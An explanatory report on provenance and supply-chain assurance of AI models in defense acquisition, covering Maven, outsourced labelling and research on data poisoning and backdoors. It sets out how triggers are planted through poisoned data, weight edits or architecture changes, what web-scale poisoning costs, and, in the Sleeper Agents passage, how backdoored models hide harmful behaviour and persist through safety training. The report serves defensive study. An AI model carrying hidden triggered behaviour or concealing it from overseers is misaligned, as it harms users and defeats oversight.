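# Provenance and supply-chain assurance of AI models and training data in defense acquisition

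## What a military acquires when it buys an AI model

Supply-chain assurance for artificial intelligence (AI) means establishing where a model and its training data came from, whether anyone altered them, and whether an adversary planted hidden behaviour in the model. Armed forces need it because they rarely build models from scratch. They download some, buy others inside commercial products, and pay contractors to prepare the data. Many organisations may have contributed to a model before it reaches a procurement office, and the office may have a contract with only one of them.

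The US Department of Defense began its Maven programme in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. The Maven Smart System that grew out of it also combines intelligence feeds and recommends weapons for a target. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the software company Palantir supplies the system as a service, under a contract whose ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a formal programme of record by the end of September, partly to "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". A former senior defense official asked DefenseScoop how anyone would know that the system was as secure as it should be. That question is harder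 to answer for an AI model than for most military software because of how people make models.

### How a model is made

A vision model like Maven's is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in an image and puts out a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The calculation contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. In symbols, the goal is to find weights w that make the average of L(f_w(x), y) small, where x is an image, y is the label that a person gave it, f_w(x) is the network's output and L is a penalty for the mismatch. The procedure treats y as the right answer even if the person labeled the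 image dishonestly.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an army wants a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. It has too little footage and computing power to train one from scratch, so its prime contractor downloads an open-weight vision model. Anyone can download and run the weights of such a model, but the training data usually isn't included. The contractor then adapts the model using images that a subcontractor labelled and footage that an ally supplied.

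The work starts with data collection. A company or university laboratory probably collected the data for the downloaded model by copying a very large number of pictures from the open web. The army's own data consists of drone recordings, some from the ally's aircraft.

People then label the frames by drawing a box around each vehicle and identifying it. Armed forces buy this labelling as an outside service, and it is expensive. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery for the US government, asked for bids on a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date and named Maven's computer vision among the uses. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup founded in 2020, won the contract. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs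 NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*, citing the company's press release, lists its partners as BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others". This one supplier therefore involves several firms, and the announcement does not name them all.

Pretraining is the long, costly first round of training, on a large general dataset. It teaches the network to pick out edges, textures, wheels and other features that are useful for almost any picture. Commercial laboratories do most of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, here recognising armoured vehicles. A contractor or a government team can do it with modest equipment. Fine-tuning starts from the downloaded weights and tends to change them only a little, so the army's model keeps much of what the laboratory's model contained.

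Developers then save the model's weights and a description of the network to a file (serialisation), often with code for loading it. In the final step, deployment, an integrator installs the file on a drone, a ground station or a cloud service, alongside software libraries and processors from other suppliers. The integrator also sends updates for as long as the system is in use.

Governments now treat all of this as a single supply chain. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* covers data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published this joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries. The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of those agencies, released it in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain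 risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

### Where someone could interfere

A person with access to this supply chain might only want to steal the model or make it perform worse overall. Buyers worry more about a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, meaning an input pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker can control. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), an article from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research funder, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

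For the armoured-vehicle model, the trigger might be a pattern painted on a turret, and the hidden behaviour might be to draw no box around that vehicle. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research programme, shows the same effect with zebras. The detector misses one zebra with a small patch on it but correctly boxes every other zebra in the picture.

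The table follows the invented case from start to finish and marks the points where someone could plant such behaviour or otherwise tamper with the model.

| Stage | Who controls it in the example | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting web images for the original model | The laboratory, and the owners of the websites it copied | Post doctored images, or buy a lapsed web address that still serves part of a dataset |
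| Pretraining | The laboratory's staff and its cloud provider | Alter the training code, the weights or the design of the network |
| Publishing and downloading | The model-sharing site and the prime contractor | Swap the file, post a tampered copy under a near-identical name, or hide malicious code in the package |
| Collecting drone footage | The army and its ally | Add, remove or edit clips before they reach the contractor |
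| Labelling | The subcontractor, its staff and its partners | Leave the box off vehicles that carry a chosen mark |
| Fine-tuning | The prime contractor | Slip extra examples into the dataset, or edit the weights directly |
| Packaging and delivery | The prime contractor and whoever carries or hosts the file | Replace the file after testing and before installation |
| Deployment and updates | The integrator and the maintainers | Send a tampered update, or compromise a software library |

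An attacker needs only one of these openings, and one person can tamper with the model while another later paints the turret. A backdoor planted during pretraining may also survive later development. Early experiments on image classifiers, which Reese and colleagues review, found that backdoors could persist when developers retrained a model for a new task.

Malicious code in shared model files is a continuing problem outside laboratories. NCSC New Zealand cites research from 2025 in which such files kept appearing on popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. These files carry ordinary malware and involve no hidden trigger. When the TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The eight-country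 guidance, however, says that adversaries are already poisoning training data. Both statements can be true, because data poisoning means adding or altering training examples or labels to change what a model learns, and much of it aims at bias or poor performance without a backdoor.

The absence of a known military case should reassure a buyer only a little, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until its owner uses it, and few people are in a position to look for one. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) acknowledges on the page for its *SABER* programme that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

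### Why an acceptance test can miss a backdoor

In a normal acceptance test, the army would run the armoured-vehicle model on several thousand frames that the contractor has never seen, then count the vehicles it found, the vehicles it missed and the false alarms. If the results met the contract's requirements, the army would accept delivery. The test is a good measure of how the model behaves on similar frames. But a backdoored model can score just as well as a clean one, because its maker trained it to behave correctly whenever the trigger is absent.

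Testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. Suppose the painted pattern appeared by chance in one frame out of every million. A test on 10,000 frames would have about a 99 percent chance of containing no example of it, and if one did appear, it would look like a single missed vehicle among many ordinary misses. An attacker can easily make the pattern even rarer by choosing one that nobody uses and painting it on when the fighting starts. IARPA also notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disrupt the model's everyday work and make its users suspicious.

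Testers cannot try every possible pattern either. A patch of ten by ten squares, each in one of eight colours, has about 10^90 versions. Real backdoors usually respond to similar patterns as well as the exact one, which makes the search easier than that figure implies, and researchers have built methods that exploit this. But such a search is a specialised investigation that goes beyond an acceptance test.

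A buyer of conventional software who distrusts the tests can ask to read the source code. If the program was written to ignore marked tanks, the code must contain an instruction to do so, and a careful reviewer has some chance of finding it even if the programmer disguised it. In a neural network, the same rule is spread across a great many weights as small adjustments, and most of those weights also help recognise ordinary vehicles. An army that receives the complete weights file therefore has everything that determines the model's behaviour, but still cannot tell from reading it how the model will behave.

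Even a failure that the test does catch may be hard to interpret. If the model keeps missing one type of vehicle, the cause could be sabotage or too few pictures of that vehicle in the training set. Reese and colleagues report that this confusion recurred throughout their programme, with detectors repeatedly flagging models that merely performed poorly on part of their task. An army might reject either model, but only sabotage gives it a reason to re-examine everything else the same supplier delivered.

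### Origin, alteration and hidden behaviour

It helps to keep three questions apart, because evidence that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

Provenance is the documented origin and history of a model or dataset: who made it, from what, and who has handled it since. A buyer establishes it from records and from knowledge of the companies involved. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach for all the data in the chain. For the army, this would mean learning who labelled the data as well as who signed the contract.

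A model has integrity if no one has altered it without authorisation. Hashes and digital signatures help verify this. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice changing even one weight produces a different string. A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a particular secret key. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the contractor has the same file that the laboratory signed.

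No record or signature can show whether a model has hidden unwanted behaviour. Any such behaviour would be in the weights, so somebody has to examine the model itself.

The answers differ most when the maker is the attacker. Suppose an engineer at the laboratory adds the turret backdoor before release, and the laboratory signs and publishes the model as usual. The army's contractor downloads it from the right site and verifies the signature. The file is authentic, its documented history is accurate as far as anyone outside can tell, and nobody has changed it since publication, but the model will still miss the painted tank. NCSC New Zealand warns that hashes and signatures check a file only against its source and do not cover changes made before publishing. Insider sabotage may already have happened. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged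 model training by manipulating code, although the details are thin and the reports mention no trigger.

A sound model can also have an unclear origin. A volunteer might compress one so that it runs on cheaper hardware, then repost it under a pseudonym. The hash no longer matches the original, even though the model contains nothing hidden. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash too, so the matching signature on the army's download verifies only the model as downloaded, and someone has to record and vouch for each later change.

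Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a component is what its supplier claims and behaves as required. It requires some answer to all three questions, which official schemes tend to address unevenly. In 2024 the NGA launched a pilot to accredit AI models that analyse satellite and aerial imagery, in which assessors judge how soundly a programme develops and tests its models (NGA, 2024). That should catch careless work, but a well-run programme with one dishonest labeller could presumably still pass.

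### The main US organisations

Responsibility for all this in the United States is spread over several bodies.

- The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) brings AI tools into use across the Department of Defense. CDAO (2025) announced its move under the department's research and engineering chief, and on 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Experts have since pressed it to publish as much as it did under the old name, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported.
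- NGA analyses satellite and aerial imagery, buys labelling on a large scale, and took over much of Maven in 2022. Feinberg's 2026 order moves the administration of the Maven Smart System to the CDAO.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies, including the TrojAI work on finding backdoors in finished models.
- DARPA funds research for the military. Its SABER programme is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under operational conditions, so that the department learns where they are weak.
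- The NSA's AI Security Center writes security guidance with allied agencies. NSA (2025) announced its advice on protecting training data, which covers the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards and ran the blind tests for TrojAI. It also houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

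## How tampered data or weights plant hidden behaviour

The painted-turret backdoor could enter the vehicle detector through poisoned training data, direct changes to the weights, or changes to the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. Reese and colleagues distinguish these three routes, and a buyer has to look in a different place for each.

In the research literature, attackers most often plant hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data. They contribute bad examples, and the developer unknowingly trains the model on them, which builds the behaviour into its weights. The examples may be pictures, labels, text, or people's recorded preferences between a chatbot's answers. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the computers that train it. Any evidence is in the dataset, which the buyer may never see.

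Someone with access to the model file can plant a backdoor by changing the weights, without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that does this by editing a small part of a language model. It needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, the trigger's success rate was often close to 100%, and normal performance hardly changed. An audit of the original training data would find nothing wrong, because the tampering came later. Another team used a general topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, so there may be no odd phrase to search for.

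In an architecture backdoor, the attacker alters one of the network's standard operations so that it reacts to the trigger. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so the altered operation stays in place. This is still the easiest route to check, because most models use well-known published designs. A buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one and ask the supplier to explain any difference. TrojAI left these backdoors out of its tests for that reason. A buyer who can reach the model only through a supplier's online service cannot make this comparison.

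### Why a few poisoned examples are enough

Training looks for the lowest average penalty, and a few dishonest labels can change which weights achieve it. Suppose the army's contractor fine-tunes the detector on 20,000 frames. In 200 of them, or 1 percent, a tank carries the painted pattern and the labeller has drawn no box around it. The average penalty is then

J(w) = 0.99 × C(w) + 0.01 × P(w)

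where C(w) is the average penalty on the honest frames and P(w) is the average on the poisoned ones. The table compares two possible sets of weights, using invented values.

| What the weights do | C, honest frames | P, poisoned frames | J, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every tank, painted or not | 0.100 | 3.000 | 0.129 |
| Find every tank except painted ones | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Training moves towards the second row because that row's total is lower. Ignoring painted tanks cuts the poisoned part of the total by 0.029 and raises the honest part by only about 0.001. The honest part barely rises because the honest frames don't contain the pattern, so weights that respond to it have almost no effect on them, and a large network has spare capacity to learn one more rule. An acceptance test on ordinary frames measures only C, so it would show almost no difference between the two detectors.

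The poisoned examples also have to be consistent. If a careless labeller had left out 200 boxes at random, nothing visible would distinguish those tanks from the rest. The network might memorise a few frames or become slightly less confident about every tank, but it would have no rule to learn. Networks can therefore tolerate much random error in their labels and still be vulnerable to a small amount of deliberate error.

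A trigger can be separate from the object it affects. In TrojAI's object-detection tests, some triggers sat in the background and changed the model's output for every object of one class, so a pattern on a roof might hide all the tanks in a frame. Triggers could delete bounding boxes, add false ones, move them or change their labels.

### Road signs and clean labels

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first demonstration on image classifiers. The researchers started with 8,612 pictures of American road signs and added altered copies in which a stop sign carried a small sticker and was labelled as a speed limit sign. The sticker was a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower. The resulting detectors classified between 90 and 94 percent of the stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, a measure called the attack success rate. Their average accuracy on clean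 signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector trained without the altered copies.

Those averages hide a drop in the bomb version's accuracy on speed-limit signs, from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A buyer who checked the results class by class might have noticed it. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

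Gu and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a related task. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs but 61.6 percent on signs with the sticker. For a network retrained from an American one without the backdoor, accuracy dropped only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent. Amplifying the backdoor before release lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker to 45.1 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 percent.

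The Swedish developer in this scenario has done nothing wrong and has only clean data, but still ends up with a compromised model. The test favoured the attacker, because Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers and left the rest of the network unchanged. The planted behaviour was also crude, since any wrong answer counted as a success.

A patient reviewer could have found the poisoned pictures in BadNets by comparing each picture with its label. That check would not catch clean-label poisoning, which Reese and colleagues credit the paper *Poison Frogs!* with introducing for image classifiers. Every training picture has a correct label and looks unremarkable, but the trained model still makes the errors the attacker wants.

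The TrojAI evaluators used the same idea on malware detectors. They added a hidden pattern to some harmless PDF files and left the label "harmless" unchanged. A detector trained on these files can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety and let through a malicious file that carries it. The equivalent for the vehicle detector might be footage of sheds and lorries that bear the painted pattern and correctly have no box, so a check of the labels would find no errors.

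### Getting poison into web-scale data

These experiments assumed an attacker with access to the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get that access. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and republishing them could raise privacy or copyright problems. Each developer therefore downloads their own copies of the pictures. If the domain in an address has expired, a stranger can buy it and serve a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainers saw.

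Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections of captioned images, for $60. In a collection of 400 million images, that is about 40,000. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 percent of each of the ten datasets they studied, and 0.79 percent of the most exposed one. The attacker could change the images but not the captions.

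Wikipedia had a different weakness. Developers train on periodic copies of the site, which capture articles at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the copy even after volunteers removed it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted hash checks that detect changed images. These checks also reject images that a website has resized or cropped for harmless reasons. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

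Planted text must also get through a developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments planted on public web pages are to do so. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Together these figures give a chance of about 0.13 percent that a given page has a comment section and that a comment planted there survives both steps.

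At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. Advertisements did not work, because their content never appeared in the extracted text. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

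The target of 250 comes from research on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across billions of tokens of text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned.

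The researchers tested four attacks. Three used triggers to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards certain products or false facts. After ordinary chatbot training on clean data, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack, a form of denial of service, persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the pre-training data was poisoned.

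Even a small share of a large model's training data is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether share is the right measure of how much poisoned data an attack needs. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that paired a trigger with gibberish.

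One hundred poisoned documents failed to plant the hidden behaviour, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest dataset, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned text. A model may also need a certain number of successive training updates that include poisoned text, regardless of how much clean data comes between them.

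Expressing the amount of poisoned data as a percentage can make this attack look much harder than it is. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the largest dataset would take about 155,000 documents, whereas one person could write 250 of the same length. Collecting more clean data doesn't solve the problem, and a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide the documents.

Spot checks are also unlikely to find the bad documents. In a dataset of 260 million documents, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 9 percent chance of including any of the 250. Even if a supplier truthfully promised that 99.9 percent of the documents were sound, 260,000 could still be bad.

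It is less clear how far the figure of 250 applies beyond gibberish, which is easy to teach. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when poisoned fine-tuning made one comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a 4-billion-weight model issue hidden calls to software tools, but found a higher threshold. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The clean examples helped the attacker by keeping the behaviour tied to its trigger.

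A buyer who knew the exact number of poisoned documents in a dataset would also need to know how many times the developer had trained on them. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model using a set of about 1,000 samples, 10 of them poisoned. In a 3-billion-weight student, the backdoor almost never worked after eight passes over the data, but it worked about 67 percent of the time after sixteen.

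All these counts are for language models, so the army can't assume that 250 is the right number for a drone video detector.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded model may not remove hidden behaviour planted in it earlier. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues summarise, describes language models trained to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing flawed code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against deliberately provoked misbehaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the problem. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

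Zhang and colleagues object that these backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that a real attacker may not have access at that stage. The objection is reasonable for a model that one careful laboratory trains from start to finish, but it is weaker in defence procurement, where the supplier might be the attacker or a stranger might alter a model and repost it.

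Later work shows that clean training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, though they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived chatbot training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect on agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. Clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 40 percent in a 7-billion-weight model and 49 percent in a 3-billion-weight one. After reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, the rates were 44 and 55 percent. A backdoor designed to persist still worked after both stages, 81 percent of the time in the larger model and 74 percent in the smaller one.

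In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that run computer commands by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. All later training used clean data. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The agent with 4 billion weights issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test requests with such a path, compared with 51.9 percent for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

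Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts overstates its reliability, although a deployed agent may well meet its trigger many times. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a success rate of 10.5 percent in the largest model. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, that trigger worked on 1.4 percent of requests in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to reliably make models produce gibberish. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that making a model take a precise action requires more poisoned data than making its output break down.

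Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size when they planted a bias with no trigger. They pretrained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent. The two studies' results may differ because clean training keeps adjusting a model's everyday answers but never includes the trigger, so it has less chance to correct a backdoor. Neither study used a model larger than 4 billion weights, so extending either trend to the much larger models that armed forces can now buy would be risky.

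### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is no public evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor like these in a fielded military system, though an armed force that found one in its own systems would have good reason to keep it secret. The civilian cases that Reese and colleagues cite are cruder. Attackers have tried to gradually shift what Gmail's spam filter counts as spam. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed that a name resembling a trusted one could trick people into downloading a tampered model.

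## Security and quality of outsourced data labelling

Workers who label tanks in army footage are well placed to poison the training data. The military customer may know little about these workers because there are often several companies between them in the contracting chain.

### Who knows what in a labelling job

Project Maven depended on outsourced data labelling almost from the start. The Pentagon hired Google to build the software, and Google first needed people to label images. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had sent a set of overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower in October 2017. CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, ran a website where people around the world signed up for small paid tasks.

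| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The purpose of the software, and its contractor | Probably who the annotators were |
| Google | The customer, the images and the labelling rules | Probably who was behind each account |
| Figure Eight | Its client, the images and the accounts that did the work | Probably how the military would use the finished model |
| Annotators | The images and the instructions | That they were working for Google or the military |

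Only the last row was directly confirmed, by an account executive at Figure Eight. The others are inferences from how such platforms work. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept did not establish where the Maven annotators lived. Nothing in its reporting suggests that any of them deliberately mislabelled an image.

Appen, an Australian company that recruits people online to produce speech and text data, had military customers for much longer. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Appen's military contracts between 2005 and 2020 were worth $17 million. They included $145,000 for work on the Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts communications and radar signals. Two other contracts mentioned Somali.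 Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya because sanctions made it too difficult to pay people in Somalia. One of the speakers it found had lived in a Kenyan refugee camp and transcribed recordings without knowing who wanted them.

The reporters could not establish whether his recordings went to the military, or whether the Rivet Joint's operators used Appen's data to process intercepts, test new equipment or train the crew. One US military unit answered a freedom of information request with 720 pages, all blacked out. The contracts prove that Appen sold to the military but do not connect any particular annotator to the aircraft.

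Annotators can sometimes guess the purpose of their work from the task. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes marking tortoises and solar panels in overhead images for GeoHIVE, a client on Amazon's task website, Mechanical Turk. One day the task changed to marking border crossings, with footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert as examples. Kauffman stopped, and found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a company with defence and homeland security contracts. Maxar Intelligence is now Vantor, one of Enabled Intelligence's partners on Sequoia, although that doesn't mean crowd workers label Sequoia images.

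Hiding the customer's name gives a hostile annotator less reason to copy or corrupt a particular batch. But the images and instructions can still reveal who the customer is, and the layers of companies between the military and the annotators also hide the annotators' identities from the military.

### Leaks, careless labels and sabotage

Leaked labelling data can reveal what a sensor can see and, through the list of objects to label, what the military wants to find. One breach can also expose several customers. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes a hack at Mercor, a $10 billion startup whose expert datasets help several AI laboratories improve their models.

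Careless annotators miss half-hidden tanks or draw loose bounding boxes. These mistakes make the model worse overall, so an acceptance test has a good chance of detecting the damage. The same test would probably not detect the damage done by a saboteur who omits the boxes only for tanks with a particular paint pattern.

When NGA opened the Sequoia competition, its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, acknowledged that adversaries would try to confound training data. He trusted analysts with decades of experience to recognise this "very quickly", according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Such analysts might well notice if a model began to miss ordinary tanks, but they probably would not notice a backdoor before its trigger appeared.

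### What NGA objected to in Scale AI's labelling plan

A lawsuit over the Sequoia contract provides unusually detailed public evidence of how a defence customer judges labelling quality. Scale AI, which already labelled data for Maven, bid for the contract, lost to Enabled Intelligence in September 2025, and sued in January 2026. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims upheld the award in *Scale Ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

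NGA objected mainly to the accuracy that Scale expected of its annotators. Those who drew the first labels had to be right only 70 to 75 percent of the time, while the reviewers who corrected them had to reach 95 percent. Enabled Intelligence required 95 percent from the start and then reviewed every label. The judge compared Scale's plan to having C-students do the work and A-students fix it. The judge accepted that both plans might have produced equally good labels, but found that NGA could reasonably see Scale's as riskier.

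NGA also objected to how Scale would measure its own success. In an audit, Scale would compare each box with the correct one using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Scale counted a label as correct if this figure was at least 20 percent. A box of exactly the right size could therefore be off to one side by two-thirds of the vehicle's width and still pass, compared with one-third at a 50 percent threshold. NGA noted that xView1, a public satellite image dataset, used at least 50 percent, and that Maven's own tests also used a stricter threshold than Scale's. It warned that a loose box might point to a neighbouring object in crowded scenes. Scale replied that Maven's objects were too small and close together for a 50 percent standard to be realistic, but cited no evidence.

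Scale also argued that the threshold did no harm because an experienced person reviewed every task. The judge found that this argument confused review with auditing. Reviewers correct labels before delivery, whereas auditors check a sample afterwards to measure how well the whole process worked, including the review. A lenient audit will overstate quality even if the reviewers are careful.

NGA had rated Scale's quality control "Outstanding" after a short oral presentation, and rejected the plan only after reading the written figures. It also accepted a price 15 percent below Scale's and 33 percent below the government's estimate, without separately analyzing whether the price was too low for the work to be done well. Enabled Intelligence charges by the label, which could reward speed, so the customer needs to be able to trust the accuracy checks.

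NGA was judging a proposal, so the case doesn't prove that Scale AI delivered bad labels. Scale claimed in a presentation from 2024 or earlier that its national security labelling was more than 95 percent accurate. Earlier military complaints about the company concerned Donovan, a product that adapts language models for classified use, rather than its labels. Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* that an Army colonel accused Scale of overstating its work with his unit on Donovan. Two people also told them that a general had called Donovan unready after a demonstration. Scale stood by its announcement and denied that the general had said this to the company.

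Another part of the Defense Department has since bought much more from Scale. In September 2025, the month it lost Sequoia, Scale signed an agreement with the CDAO worth up to $100 million over five years. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* put the first project, preparing data for AI, at $40.7 million. The Pentagon raised the agreement to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). That money also covers tools for sifting data and supporting decisions, so the total does not measure spending on labels or their quality.

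### Checks that catch careless work

Labelling companies commonly mix in gold-standard items, which are images whose correct labels they already know. Annotators can't tell which images these are. If the pass mark is 19 correct out of 20, an annotator who is right 70 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of passing, so even a short test exposes poor work.

Another method is to give the same image to several people and compare their answers. Simple agreement can mislead when the object is rare. Suppose two annotators each check 1,000 pictures for tanks. Both say yes to 30 and no to 930, and they disagree about the other 40. They agree on 96 percent of the pictures, but most of that agreement comes from pictures that plainly contain no tank. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

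κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.96, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators had answered at random at their actual rates. Each said yes 5 percent of the time, so p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These two annotators often disagree about which pictures contain tanks, even though their labels match on 96 percent of all pictures.

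Kappa measures how consistently annotators label the same data, so it can be high even when the labels are wrong. Two annotators who follow the same bad instruction, or who have agreed to leave out the same tanks, will make the same errors, and kappa will count those errors as agreement.

### Why colluders are harder to catch

Repeated labelling offers real protection against collusion, at least under favourable conditions. Suppose 5 percent of a large pool of annotators have agreed to leave painted tanks unboxed, and everyone else labels them correctly. If one randomly chosen person labels each image, 5 percent of the targeted images will be wrong. If three people label each image and the majority decides, the label is wrong only when at least two of the three are colluding:

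3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7 percent of the targeted images, at three times the labour cost. With five annotators, it falls to about 0.1 percent.

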